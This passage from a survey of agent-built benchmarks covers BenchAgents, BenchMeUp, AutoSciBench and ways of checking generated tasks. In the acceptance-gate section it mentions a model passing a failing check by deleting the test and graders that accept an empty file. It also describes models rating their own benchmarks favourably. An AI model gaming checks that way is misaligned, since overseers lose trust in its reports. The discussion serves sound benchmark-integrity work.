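| Clarity | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
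| Completeness | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Consistency | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Feasibility | 0.93 | code | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Depending on how much the failures overlapped, 84% to 93% of the calendar tasks passed all four checks, but only 40% to 73% of the text tasks did. BA-Text therefore needed about 2,700 to 5,000 drafts to produce 2,000 tasks.

The figures for BA-Calendar cast some doubt on Butt and colleagues' conclusion that the model-based checks are reliable. The consistency check passed 96% of tasks but disagreed with people on 7 of the 50 tasks sampled (14%). If it rejected about 2 of the 50, in line with its overall rate, then at least 5 of the 7 disagreements were tasks that it passed and a person rejected. If every human rejection is counted as correct, roughly one task in ten would get through with a mismatch between the prompt and the record.

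The text feasibility check is also weak. It passed 73% of tasks, and GPT-4o agreed with people's judgments 76% of the time. If people also found about 73% of tasks feasible, a check that passed every task would agree with them almost as often.

Butt and colleagues write that they exclude every task that fails a check, yet they also report how often models recognise infeasible problems in BA-Calendar. The benchmark must therefore include some infeasible problems, but the paper doesn't explain how they got there. Including them is reasonable, because a good scheduler should notice when no time fits, but the feasibility check then has to label tasks instead of removing them.

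The generation program may produce such problems by accident. The function that builds the schedules receives the candidate answer without the constraints, so it could leave everyone free for the meeting but not for the buffer.

### Seven models in 2024, and later results

Butt and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They reported the fraction of constraints that each answer satisfied and the share of answers that satisfied them all. For most models, the second score was nearly 50% lower than the first. On BA-Calendar, o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, had the smallest gap.

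Scores fell as constrainedness rose. In both benchmarks, GPT-4o's rate of fully correct answers dropped at each higher level of constrainedness, excluding levels with ten or fewer tasks. Part of the drop is expected because a fully correct answer must meet every constraint. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, meets two constraints 81% of the time and six only 53% of the time. But the fraction of constraints satisfied also fell, so this effect doesn't explain all of the drop.

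Most of the models correctly identified fewer than 40% of the infeasible calendar problems, compared with 70% for o1-preview. However, o1-preview, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 also tended to answer that no solution existed when one did. This lowered their scores even on simple constraints such as the meeting's length, since an answer without a meeting has no length to check. A low score on a simple constraint can therefore result from these wrong answers rather than from difficulty with the constraint itself.

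All the models did badly on high-priority meetings, and the prompts may be part of the reason. One sample task is to schedule a 60-minute meeting with a five-minute buffer, but the prompt doesn't specify which start times are allowed. The omission doesn't matter in that task because the grader accepts any suitable slot. If the meeting had to take the first available slot, the right answer would be 9:35 if meetings could start every five minutes, but 9:45 if they could start only every 15 minutes. If the priority prompts also leave this out, some of the recorded failures are valid answers that were marked wrong.

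These scores soon went out of date. In 2025, Balachandran and colleagues found that o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which are trained to reason before answering, fully solved at least 80% of BA-Calendar problems, while models without this training stayed below 50%. Accuracy still fell as constrainedness rose. The reasoning models improved most on buffer and priority constraints, though priority remained difficult.

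*BANGLAPLAN* (2026) tests similar skills with planning problems in Bangla, 25.6% of which are infeasible. Models that reasoned first matched the expected answer in 80.3% to 98.7% of cases, compared with at most 30.9% for direct answers. With reasoning switched on, one 27-billion-parameter model's rate of wrongly declining to give a plan fell from 41.0% to 2.0%. Two models did worse than a baseline that always answers "infeasible". A benchmark with infeasible tasks should report this baseline, just as τ-bench needs a comparison with an agent that does nothing.

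In *BANGLAPLAN*, the wrong plans from Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, mostly broke firm constraints. Wrong plans from GPT-6.1 Sol more often differed from the expected plan in how they settled a tie. The exact rule for choosing between valid answers therefore matters more as solvers improve.

### How much the developers supplied

An appendix to the 2024 paper lists whether each part of the two designs came from the developers' initial instructions, the model, or the developers' later additions.

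| Part | BA-Calendar: instructions | BA-Calendar: model | BA-Calendar: added later | BA-Text: instructions | BA-Text: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Constraints | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Checks | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Scoring rules | 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 15 | 5 | 9 | 13 |

People supplied 13 of the 28 parts of BA-Calendar, including the requirement that participants be available, the feasibility check and the measure of constrainedness. The model supplied the other 15, but six of those are scoring rules, most of which follow directly from the list of constraints. Butt and colleagues describe the buffer as a new idea from the planning agent, although their table credits it to the developers' instructions.

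In BA-Text, GPT-4o mainly filled in a design that people had made. The developers had already defined six kinds of constraint and listed the writers, roles and documents, such as a chef writing a recipe or an engineer writing a technical report. The six constraints listed in the table as GPT-4o's are examples of those six kinds.

Butt and colleagues also measured how much the developers changed the agents' work. They counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each original text into its edited version, and divided the total by the length of the longer text.

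| Text | BA-Calendar | BA-Text |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the data | 34% | 2% |
| Plan for the checks | 41% | 15% |
| Plan for scoring | 0% | 25% |
| Code for the data | 14% | 15% |
| Code for the checks | 34% | 5% |
| Code for scoring | 25% | 8% |

Weighted by length, the changes amount to about 24% of the calendar code and 9% of the text code. Butt and colleagues attribute the difference to the logical conditions in BA-Calendar, which code has to handle exactly. They also believe the extra editing improved the calendar tasks. This is plausible, but the pass rates may also be higher because calendars are easier to check than articles.

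The number of characters changed does not measure how long the review took or how much skill it needed. A programmer may spend an hour finding one wrong comparison sign, and changing it can correct the grading of every task. The BA-Text code may also have needed fewer edits because it leaves the difficult judgements to GPT-4o.

### Limits and replies

Butt and colleagues acknowledge that the planning agent may misinterpret the developer's instructions or lack knowledge of the subject. Their safeguard is that a developer reviews every plan before the other agents use it. This is reasonable, and the edits to BA-Calendar suggest that it was necessary. But the quality of the result then depends on human work, so a builder who skips the review to save time cannot expect the same quality.

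BenchAgents also acknowledges that GPT-4o filled every role, and replies that a developer can assign a different model to each. The design allows this, but the 2024 paper doesn't test whether it helps. Separate roles make it easier to locate a fault, but they don't provide independent judgments when the same model fills them all. If GPT-4o misunderstands what "first available slot" means, it may make the same mistake in the generator, the feasibility check and the grader, and the three will agree. The paper also doesn't compare this setup with a single model doing all four jobs without separate roles, so the advantage of dividing the work is argued for but not measured.

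BA-Text is the most exposed to shared mistakes. People reviewed GPT-4o's grading of its own articles on 20 tasks. They agreed with all of its judgements about the topic but only 70% of those about constraints that apply to each item in a list.

Some of the constraints are also easy to avoid. A sample prompt for an article on underfitting, a fault in machine learning models, requires a further example if the article mentions neural networks, so a writer can satisfy the condition by not mentioning them.

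Running several agents also costs more than running a program alone or calling a model once. For BA-Calendar, a model has to write each prompt and judge its clarity, completeness and consistency. Butt and colleagues don't give a total cost, but they suggest that smaller models might eventually reduce it. A builder can save money now by using code wherever the rules are exact, which also avoids the disagreements between GPT-4o and human reviewers.

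The five checks cover a prompt and its constraints, but an agentic task also has an environment. *Embodied-BenchClaw* (2026), a multi-agent system that builds tests of spatial reasoning for embodied AI such as robots, describes BenchAgents as closely related work focused on text generation. When a task involves software, counting free slots is not enough to show that the task is feasible. The builder has to run a solution in the environment and confirm that the grader accepts it.

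## Generating tasks that run: environments, reference solutions and tests

An executable task is a package of files that a harness can start, hand to an agent and grade. In *SkillsBench* (2026), which tests how much packaged know-how helps agents, each task has four parts: an instruction, an environment, a reference solution and a verifier, which is a program that grades the agent's work. The environment is usually a container, an isolated copy of an operating system with the files and software the task needs. A text file called a Dockerfile lists the steps for building it. The parts must also be consistent with each other. If the instruction asks for a report in one folder and the verifier checks another, the task is broken even though each part works by itself.

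A generator has to try compiling an old Java project to find out whether it still compiles, and the attempt often fails. *EnvAgent* (2026), a multi-agent system that builds containers for scientific software, attempted the same 54 repositories with each of several models. Depending on the model, 66.7% to 90.7% of the attempts produced a container that built and ran, compared with 37.0% to 51.9% for two baseline agents.

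It helps to build the environment before writing the instruction, solution and verifier. *FACET* (2026), which generates command-line tasks, builds the container, starts it and records what it contains. A model then writes the other three parts from that record, so it does not have to guess file names or software versions.

### From a specification to search rules and a plan: BenchMeUp

*BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) automates the whole process of building software engineering benchmarks. A researcher describes the benchmark in ordinary language, specifying the kind of task, what each instance of it contains, the permitted sources, what counts as a correct answer, and any exclusions. In the paper's running example, the researcher asks for real bugs in popular, actively maintained Java projects, each with a test that exposes the bug.

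Several agents search at once and may interpret words such as "popular" differently, so one may accept a project with 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) while another requires 1,000. A language model therefore turns the description into search rules before the search begins. For the Java example, a project needs at least 100 stars, 1,000 commits (recorded changes), 20 closed bug reports and some activity in the past year. The commit must appear to fix a real bug and must change both the program and its tests.

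The model also writes a construction plan, which lists the files to produce, the stages of work and the checks for each stage. Another model compares the rules and the plan with the description and flags what needs revising. If it still flags problems after a set number of rounds, the researcher has to step in. Passing this review only means that the rules fit the description, so the researcher still has to decide whether 100 stars is a sensible reading of "popular".

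### Building, replaying and packaging

The rest of the work runs in parallel:

1. Four search agents look for candidates on GitHub. They receive summaries of each other's searches, so that they explore different places. A candidate joins the shared pool only after a script confirms that its repository and commit exist.
2. Four construction agents each take a candidate and follow the plan. They also receive summaries of problems that other agents have already solved.
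3. After each stage, BenchMeUp copies the agent's files into a fresh container and runs the scripts there. Bouzenia and Pradel call this replay. Any failure goes back to the agent, which can revise its files. If it keeps failing, BenchMeUp drops the candidate.
4. BenchMeUp packages the finished instances behind one set of commands, such as "build" and "run tests", and checks them again in a fresh container through those commands.

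One candidate was a commit to the Java project SOS with the message "Fix bug with observation identifier becoming too long". The construction agent split the commit into a patch with the new test and a patch with the repair. Adding only the test to the older code produced the buggy version. Replay then checked that the new test failed on this version and passed on the repaired one. It also checked that the scripts accepted the known repair and rejected an empty patch.

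SWE-bench used the same fail-to-pass logic in a pipeline designed for one kind of task. BenchMeUp derives the procedure from the description, so a researcher can request a different kind of task without writing a new pipeline.

Replay was necessary. Of the 198 instances that BenchMeUp eventually built, 108 (55%) had failed at least one replay. In 82 of the 170 replay failures, the build relied on something left over in the agent's container, and in another 47 the test scripts failed in the new container. Systems such as *Meta-Task* (2026), in which an agent writes a complete command-line task and must run the solution and tests itself, therefore benefit from a second run outside the agent's container.

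### What BenchMeUp produced

Bouzenia and Pradel requested 50 instances of each of four tasks: fixing a bug (program repair), writing a test that triggers a reported bug (issue reproduction), finding compiler settings that make a C program run faster (compiler autotuning), and fixing code flagged by SonarQube, a program that looks for likely mistakes.

| Task | Candidates tried | Built | Packaged | Valid | Minutes per instance | Cost per instance |
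|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program repair | 106 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 44.7 | $0.77 |
| Issue reproduction | 88 | 50 | 49 | 39 | 20.7 | $0.60 |
| Compiler autotuning | 52 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 14.8 | $1.26 |
| SonarQube warnings | 86 | 48 | 47 | 45 | 63.5 | $0.52 |
| Total or average | 332 | 198 | 196 | 180 | 36 | $0.79 |

Bouzenia and Pradel used their own scripts to check the instances against seven criteria, from having a real source to producing the expected outcome. They counted an instance as valid if it met all seven, and 91% did.

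Given the same four descriptions, Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, delivered 200 instances at $0.07 each, but only 10 were valid. Each valid instance therefore cost $1.40, compared with about $0.87 for BenchMeUp.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Codex. It ran on deepseek-v4-flash, the inexpensive model that BenchMeUp used for construction, while BenchMeUp used the stronger Claude Opus 5 for its rules, plans and searches. This may partly explain why only 121 of Codex's instances were real, distinct and within the description's limits. But Codex also did badly at construction, where both systems used the same model. Only 30 of the 91 instances that had all the required files would build, and replay would have caught the others.

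### The cost of a 500-task benchmark

At BenchMeUp's average rates, 500 instances would cost 500 × $0.79 = $395 and take 500 × 36 minutes = 300 hours, or 12.5 days. This is elapsed time with four construction agents working at once on one machine, so more machines would shorten it. The SonarQube run, for example, built 48 instances in its full 48 hours, which the paper records as 60 minutes each.

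If only 91% of the instances are valid, the builder needs about 550 to get 500 valid ones. This raises the cost to about $435 and the time to nearly 14 days. The builder would also need roughly 920 candidates, based on BenchMeUp's rate of 1.7 candidates per instance built.

A stronger model works faster but costs more. When Claude Opus 5 also did the construction on three of the four tasks, an instance took 9 minutes instead of 25 and cost about $10. At that rate, 500 instances would take 75 hours and cost about $5,000. Opus 5 also succeeded with 40 candidates that the cheaper model had dropped, so it may be worth the money when suitable material is scarce.

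These figures exclude the work of finding the 50 invalid instances among the 550. If a programmer who earns $60 an hour spends 15 minutes on each of the 550, the inspection costs $8,250, about 19 times as much as the models. The researcher also has to write the description, which averaged 1,291 words and went through up to six revisions. Bouzenia and Pradel acknowledge that their knowledge of the system may have made their descriptions easier for it to handle.

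### Why a task that runs may still be invalid

Existing tools for the four tasks could run on 189 of the 196 packaged instances, but Bouzenia and Pradel warn that successful execution does not establish validity. They inspected 40 instances by hand and found three invalid ones, all in issue reproduction. In two of them, the construction agent had written its own description of the problem instead of copying the GitHub issue. In the third, the test exercised a helper function unrelated to the issue.

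Six of the 40 also had a faulty "check" command, which combines the other commands into a single verdict. For example, if a patch marked the bug-exposing test as skipped, no test failed, so the command accepted the patch.

Replay missed these faults because the construction agent writes the checks as well as the instance. Running them in a clean container shows that the two are consistent, but both can contain the same mistake. Four issue-reproduction instances passed replay even though their tests did not go from failing to passing, which the description required.

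An instance can also stop working after it is built. Some of the seven instances that the existing tools could not use had broken because outside software had since changed. Bouzenia and Pradel recommend saving a snapshot of the finished container, since the same Dockerfile may build a different container a few months later.

### Making scientific tasks harder: AutoSciBench

A bug fix comes with code, a solution and often a test, but a scientific question may have none of these, so the generator also has to find or create the data. AutoSciBench, by Kim and colleagues, does this for computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging. It plans tasks at two levels, called concepts and recipes. A concept specifies the field, the type of data and the operations the task should require. A recipe specifies which data to use, how to calculate the answer and what to leave out of the question.

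In one example, the concept is predicting a crystal's structure from the sizes of its ions. The recipe provides the sizes and the classification rules in two files but leaves out the formulas. To identify the structure of CsPbBr₃, the agent has to calculate two ratios from the sizes and apply the rules, which give "distorted perovskite". The grader only has to compare the agent's answer with the expected text.

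AutoSciBench adapts the difficulty by having the generator model attempt each task three times. A task is easy if all three attempts succeed, moderate if some do and hard if none do. If the task is not both hard and verifiable, the model revises the recipe. After four unsuccessful recipe revisions in a row, it also changes the concept. The process runs for up to ten rounds.

One task asked how many original molecules were in a sample, given the short genetic barcodes attached to them. At first, the answer was the number of different barcodes. The revised data included sequencing errors, so some barcodes were misreadings of others. All three attempts counted the misreadings as separate molecules. Adding these errors is a good way to make the task harder, because researchers face the same problem with real sequencing data.

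Three attempts are a noisy measure, however. A model that solves a task half the time has a 1/8 chance of failing three times in a row. Over ten rounds, it has a 74% chance of doing so at least once (1 − (7/8)¹⁰), even if the revisions change nothing. When Claude Opus 4.8 later attempted the benchmarks it had generated, it scored 51% in biology, 62% in materials science and 74% in clinical imaging. Some of these tasks had never reached the "hard" level, but others may have reached it by luck.

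The drops of more than 20 points relative to human-made benchmarks also occurred only on the tasks that Opus 4.8 generated. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the generator, accuracy fell by 5.7 points in biology and 18.1 in materials science. GPT-6 Astra averaged 94.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks across the three fields, so those tasks were already close to saturation. Kim and colleagues did not make this comparison for clinical imaging, where the human-made benchmark has open-ended answers.

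### How Kim and colleagues scored quality

Two LLM judges rated the human-made and generated tasks from 1 to 5 on three criteria. Verifiability means the question has one clear answer that someone can check from the data. Usefulness means scientific relevance, and fitness means the task requires the planning and tool use expected of an agent.

| Field | Measure | Human-made | By Opus 4.8 | By GPT-5.6 Sol |
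|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | Verifiability | 2.43 | 3.08 | 4.08 |
| | Average of all three | 3.18 | 3.93 | 4.28 |
| Materials science | Verifiability | 4.76 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| | Average of all three | 2.54 | 3.87 | 4.06 |
| Clinical imaging | Verifiability | 2.38 | 2.99 | 3.60 |
| | Average of all three | 2.23 | 3.07 | 4.02 |

The generated tasks have a higher average score than the human-made ones in every field, even in materials science, where they are less verifiable. The human-made materials science tasks scored below 1.5 for both usefulness and fitness, which is understandable for a benchmark that mostly tests whether a model can write code for one software library.

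The judges were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same models that generated the tasks. Opus 4.8 rated GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks above its own, so simple favouritism does not explain the scores, but both models may still prefer the way models write. A more serious problem is that the judges saw the question and the data but not the reference answer, so a wrong reference answer could not lower a task's rating. The ratings are weak evidence that the tasks are correct, and a builder would still need specialists to check the answers.

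AutoSciBench is also much more expensive than BenchMeUp. It costs $22 to $114 per question, depending on the field and the model, so a set of 500 would cost about $11,000 to $57,000. Most of the money goes to creating the data and to repeated attempts to solve the tasks.

### Adapting existing datasets to a new goal

Builders can avoid some of this work by reusing data that people have already labelled. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu et al., 2026) describes BenchHarness, a system that starts from a user's goal, such as testing whether a model can follow one speaker when several talk at once. Its planner divides the goal into one to three subtasks, searches for datasets that might suit each one, inspects samples and drafts a way to adapt them. If no dataset fits a subtask, the planner revises the subtask. An executor then writes the questions, reviews them, repairs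 each one at most once, and finally accepts or rejects it.

In one case, the user wanted animal questions that require background knowledge. BenchHarness found a photograph of a German Shepherd with a breed label, then searched the web for the breed's history. German Shepherds traditionally kept flocks inside the boundaries of their grazing land. In the resulting question, people on a farm will take over some of the dog's duties, and the model being tested must identify which change would replace the dog's traditional role while leaving it useful work. The model must also recognize the breed from the photograph, because only the generator has the label.

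Xiong and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to build 16 benchmarks of 200 questions each, which combine text with images, audio or both. Human reviewers checked every answer with help from the same model and judged 98.2% of the questions correct. For six benchmarks, the researchers also tested models on the original versions of the same samples. The models scored 80% to 100% on the originals and 5.8 to 72.7 points lower on the new questions, so old data can produce difficult tests.

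Because of the remaining errors, differences of a point or two between the best models on such a benchmark mean little. On the geography benchmark, reviewers judged 96.5% of the questions correct, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.5%, so it must have matched the answer key on at least four of the seven faulty questions. Some faulty questions have two defensible answers, and a good model can match the key on those by chance.

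BenchHarness produces questions rather than environments for an agent to act in. Its method of finding and adapting data could supply material for an agentic benchmark, but the builder would still have to make the container, the reference solution and the tests.

### Using simulated worlds: Embodied-BenchClaw

*Embodied-BenchClaw* applies a similar approach to spatial reasoning, using simulators as well as photographs and existing datasets. Three agents handle planning, construction and quality control in five stages, from interpreting the request to reporting results. Developers fixed the order of the steps in advance. The system checks each step and, if one fails, repairs it and reruns only the steps that depend on it.

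A simulator records where every object is, so a program can calculate the answer without asking a model to judge an image. On a benchmark of 5,000 questions about aerial views, models averaged 65.39% with the images and 29.82% without them, while random guessing gave 33.30%, so the models could not work out the answers from the wording alone. This comparison takes little effort and is worth running on any benchmark built from images or files.

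Embodied-BenchClaw tests scene understanding, not robot control. A benchmark for robot control would also have to simulate what happens after each action.

### Choosing a source of tasks

These systems draw on four kinds of source material, which have different strengths.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Ease of checking | Risk of contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository history | About $0.79 per task in BenchMeUp, plus review | High, because someone needed the change | Good when the fix came with a test, though the test may be too narrow or too strict | High for old, popular projects, because the fix is public |
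| Existing datasets | Low, because people have already labelled the data | Varies, and a new question may seem contrived | Good for the original labels, weaker for reasoning added later | Moderate: the data may be familiar, but the question is new |
| Simulated worlds | High for the simulator, low for each further task | Limited to what the simulator includes | Very good, because a program knows the full state | Low if new settings produce new tasks |
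| Documents | Under a cent per question in AutoBencher's largest runs, much more if the task needs data | Real facts, but often an artificial task | Difficult when a model has to interpret the text | High if the agent can find the document online |

Sources can also be combined. AutoSciBench takes its methods of analysis from scientific papers, and then reuses, downloads or simulates the data.

For software skills, repository history is usually the best source of tasks, because they come from real work and many already have tests. Using recent changes to less famous projects probably reduces the risk of contamination. In BenchMeUp's issue-reproduction set, 37 of the 50 instances came from changes merged in 2026, and the median project had 199 stars, compared with 14,738 in an established benchmark for the same task. However, Bouzenia and Pradel did not measure whether this reduced contamination.

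Simulation suits abilities that depend on clear rules, especially if the builder expects to need new tasks often. *A²utoLPBench* (2026) can generate a new batch of linear optimisation problems for every evaluation. Its generator comes in a container with a fixed software environment, because different software could change the tasks and make results from different batches hard to compare.

In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) thinks most benchmarks would be better with fewer tasks of higher quality, and finds many synthetic tasks too far from anything a professional would recognise. This view draws on experience with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks that many contributors took from their own jobs. Some of these tasks took an author and a reviewer well over forty hours. The argument is strong for a benchmark meant to test the best models, but a company that needs hundreds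 of routine tasks to compare versions of its own agent can accept less polish, provided that the tasks are correct.

### An acceptance gate for every task

A generated task, whatever its source, should pass four tests before it enters the benchmark. The builder's own software should run these tests, so that the result does not depend on what the task-writing agent reports.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
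|---|---|---|
| Build the environment from scratch | Missing software, dead links and files left over from the authoring agent's container | Later changes in outside software, and answers left where an agent can find them |
| Run the reference solution, which must pass | Impossible tasks, wrong file paths and tests that contradict the solution | Tests that accept only this solution, and solutions that use information the agent lacks |
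| Grade the unmodified environment, which must fail | Tests that always pass and tasks that are already complete | Failures for an unrelated reason, and graders that reward some trivial action |
| Repeat the runs, which must agree | Results that depend on timing, chance or a network connection | Rare failures, and graders that are wrong every time |

For the clean build, Bercovich recommends fixing the versions of all software and avoiding live outside services. FACET uses one clean container to check that the unmodified task fails and another to check that the reference solution passes, so neither run can affect the other.

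To be good evidence that a task can be solved, the reference solution must work from the information available to the agent. If the task is to find out why a server keeps crashing, a solution that immediately changes the right setting shows that the grader accepts the answer, but not that anyone could discover it. Bercovich wants the solution to run the commands an investigator would use and then make the repair.

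Writing the tests separately from the solution also helps. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, derives its tests from the requirements without using the solution. If the solution then passes, two separate readings of the requirements agree.

The unmodified environment has to fail the tests because it lacks the behaviour the task asks for. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding agents in a game engine, requires the starting project to load and compile, but to fail on the behaviour that the makers deliberately removed. A crash caused by a missing file would also count as a failure, but it would not show whether the tests check for that behaviour.

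This step needs an exception for tasks where the agent should change nothing, such as τ-bench tasks in which the customer makes a forbidden request. For these tasks, the grader has to check something else, such as whether the agent told the customer that the request was against the rules.

A builder needs more repetitions to find rarer failures. A grader that wrongly rejects a correct solution 5% of the time still has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of accepting it five times in a row. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the builder needs 59 runs, or about 300 if the grader fails 1% of the time. Bercovich's standard is no failures in hundreds of runs. This is practical for short tests, because only the grader has to run again on the finished work.

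A task can pass all four steps even if its tests accept wrong solutions. Suppose the task is to produce a table of sales by region, but the grader only checks that a file called `report.csv` exists. The environment builds, the reference solution passes, the unmodified environment fails and repeated runs give the same result, but an agent that creates an empty file would also pass. The four steps grade only the reference solution and the unmodified environment, so they don't show whether the tests reject incorrect attempts. GameEngineBench therefore also graded deliberately incorrect programs to see how many its tests would reject.

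None of the four steps compares the instruction with the tests either, so they would not detect the two BenchMeUp instances in which an agent had invented its own description of the bug. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds tasks to diagnose why agents fail, adds two reviews to the runs. The first checks the grader's code for conditions that the agent could not know about or that depend on outside services. In the second, a separate agent looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions. This agent can report a problem but cannot edit the task, and it found invalid tasks that had passed every run.

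After any repair, all the steps have to run again, as they do in FACET for up to five rounds. A model can make a failing reference solution pass by correcting the solution or by deleting the test it failed. The builder should therefore record every change to the tests and review any that make them less strict.

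## Testing whether a machine-made benchmark can be trusted

The acceptance gate tests tasks one at a time, but a benchmark can mislead even if every task runs. A search for hard questions may collect the ones with wrong answer keys. The generator may write questions that favor it, or lower the solvers' scores in ways unrelated to ability. Scores on the finished benchmark may also not predict how models do on anything else.

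### Why hard questions collect wrong answer keys

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions and 50 of them have wrong answer keys, which is about AutoBencher's error rate. A model answers 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, so it fails 190 of them, and it also fails all 50 questions with wrong keys. Those 50 make up 21% of its 240 failures, though they are only 5% of all the questions. If a builder keeps only the failed questions, about one key in five in the resulting benchmark will be wrong.

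The problem grows as models improve. A model that answers 95% of the sound questions correctly fails only about 48 of them, so more than half of its failures come from wrong keys.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, expresses the effect as a formula:

share of wrong keys among the kept questions = π × *c* ÷ *f*,

where π is the share of wrong keys in the whole set, *c* is the share of wrong-key questions that the filter keeps, and *f* is the share of all questions that it keeps. In the example, this is 0.05 × 1 ÷ 0.24, or 0.21.

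Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for testing image classifiers, because people have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice. According to the relabelling that Guo mainly relies on, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. One older classifier misclassifies about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those have wrong labels. A set of 66 classifiers all misclassify 1,892 images, and 61% of those with a clear verdict have wrong labels. Only 11% are what a builder hopes to find, correctly labelled pictures of one object that none of the classifiers recognises.

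Questions for language models show the same pattern. *MMGist* (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks that combine text and images. A manual check of the 695 questions that all 12 models failed found faults in 27.8%. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 MMLU questions with an earlier error check. The 6.25% with known errors were much harder for models than the rest.

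People who write benchmarks by hand run into this problem too. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 very hard questions by specialists, who had to write questions that the models of the time failed. In *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed every question with help from models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Where they changed the question or its answer, the scores of seven models rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. Experts made the final decisions, but models had suggested some of the corrections, so part of the rise may come from answer keys that moved towards the models' answers.

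Human review may remove many of the errors that enter a benchmark when it is filtered for difficulty. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong, from which people picked out the clear pictures of a single object. Guo had an annotator label 200 of the released images without seeing any model's output. Of the 140 that the annotator could decide, 10% had wrong labels, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. When Guo applied a similar filter to ImageNet images without any human selection afterwards, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. However, the two sets contain different images, and the 60 undecided images make the 10% figure very uncertain.

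A cleaned set can also stay difficult, though it may be much smaller. Guo took 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. According to both relabellings, 444 of them (8%) showed only the labelled object. Other classifiers scored 22% on all 5,735 images and 44% on these 444.

Checks by language models remove some faults, but people still find others. In *DisastQA* (2026), a set of questions about disaster management, 15–20% of the model-written drafts had factual errors and 10–15% had ambiguous wording. In *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, human annotators found at least one defect in 49 of the 301 generated questions (16.3%) that had passed every check by a language model. Most of the 49 failed only one criterion, and the most common complaint was about readability, so the share with wrong answers was probably much lower than 16.3%.

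### Whether generators favour themselves

The worked example assumes that every model fails a question with a wrong answer key. However, the model that wrote the key may pass, because it can repeat its mistake when it answers the question.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that such repeated mistakes are the main reason models do better on their own benchmarks. They had seven models write questions in mathematics and language understanding, then answer their own and one another's. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the group's average accuracy. This ratio was higher on a model's own questions than on a human-made benchmark, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group averages 60%, a model of average ability would score about 66% on its own mathematics questions.

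To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues let each model write answer keys for questions that people had written. This alone raised the ratio by 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding. A model's writing style and choice of subjects had much smaller effects. The effects overlap, since they add up to more than the total, but wrong answer keys account for 67% of their sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

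*Silencer* addresses this by using several generators, which share topics, reword one another's questions and compare answers before settling on an answer key. The system then gives more weight to generators whose results agree with those of the combined benchmark. Across several tasks, the average correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Relying on agreement within the group is risky, however, because models that share a mistake will also agree.

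Letting the same model write the test and judge the answers makes its bias toward itself worse. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) gave both jobs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 in turn. Each model wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated them into English. Each model ranked itself first on its own benchmark, with an average rank between 1.1 and 1.2, while the other two gave it an average rank between 1.5 and 1.8.

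When a separate scoring program judged the translations, the models gained only 0.09 to 0.24 places on their own texts, compared with 0.26 to 0.55 when they also acted as judge. Instructions to vary the topic and style did not remove the bias. Xu and colleagues chose languages in which models are weak, because scores in widely used languages were too close to perfect to measure the bias. The effect may therefore differ in size for English questions with exact answers, though they also found self-bias in open-ended conversation.

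BenchBench found smaller and less consistent effects. Zheng and colleagues collected 16,669 generated questions and kept 14,893 after removing broken ones. On the English computer science questions, GPT models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on questions from their own family than on other questions, and Gemini models scored 1.8 points higher. But Qwen models scored 3.1 points lower on their own family's questions, and Claude 9.1 points lower. Claude's questions were harder for all models, but only by about three points on those with exact answers, so difficulty explains only part of Claude's gap.

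These results are compatible with *Silencer*. Zheng and colleagues removed questions with suspected wrong answer keys before they compared the families. This would also remove much of the bias that Yuan and colleagues traced to wrong keys. Self-bias is therefore most worrying when one model writes the questions, supplies the keys and judges open-ended answers.

Choosing the strongest available model to write benchmark questions does not reliably produce good ones. In BenchBench, the correlation between how well models answered questions and how well they wrote them was only 0.37. The share of broken questions ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for a Qwen model.

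### What happens when an agent is rewarded for difficulty: AutoBenchmark

In AutoBenchmark, the framework from Li and colleagues at Meta, a review of each version is meant to stop the agent from succeeding with impossible tasks. Each run has ten rounds with three stages:

1. Create: the agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, decides what ability to measure, compares at least three designs and builds ten tasks.
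2. Solve: Muse Spark 1.1 and a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, attempt each task once.
3. Analyse: LLM judges review the benchmark, and the agent studies their verdicts along with the solvers' scores and trajectories.

The judges apply five criteria: construct validity (whether the tasks measure the stated ability), correctness, feasibility, usefulness and an overall verdict. The agent always continues from the version with the lowest solver score among those that passed all five.

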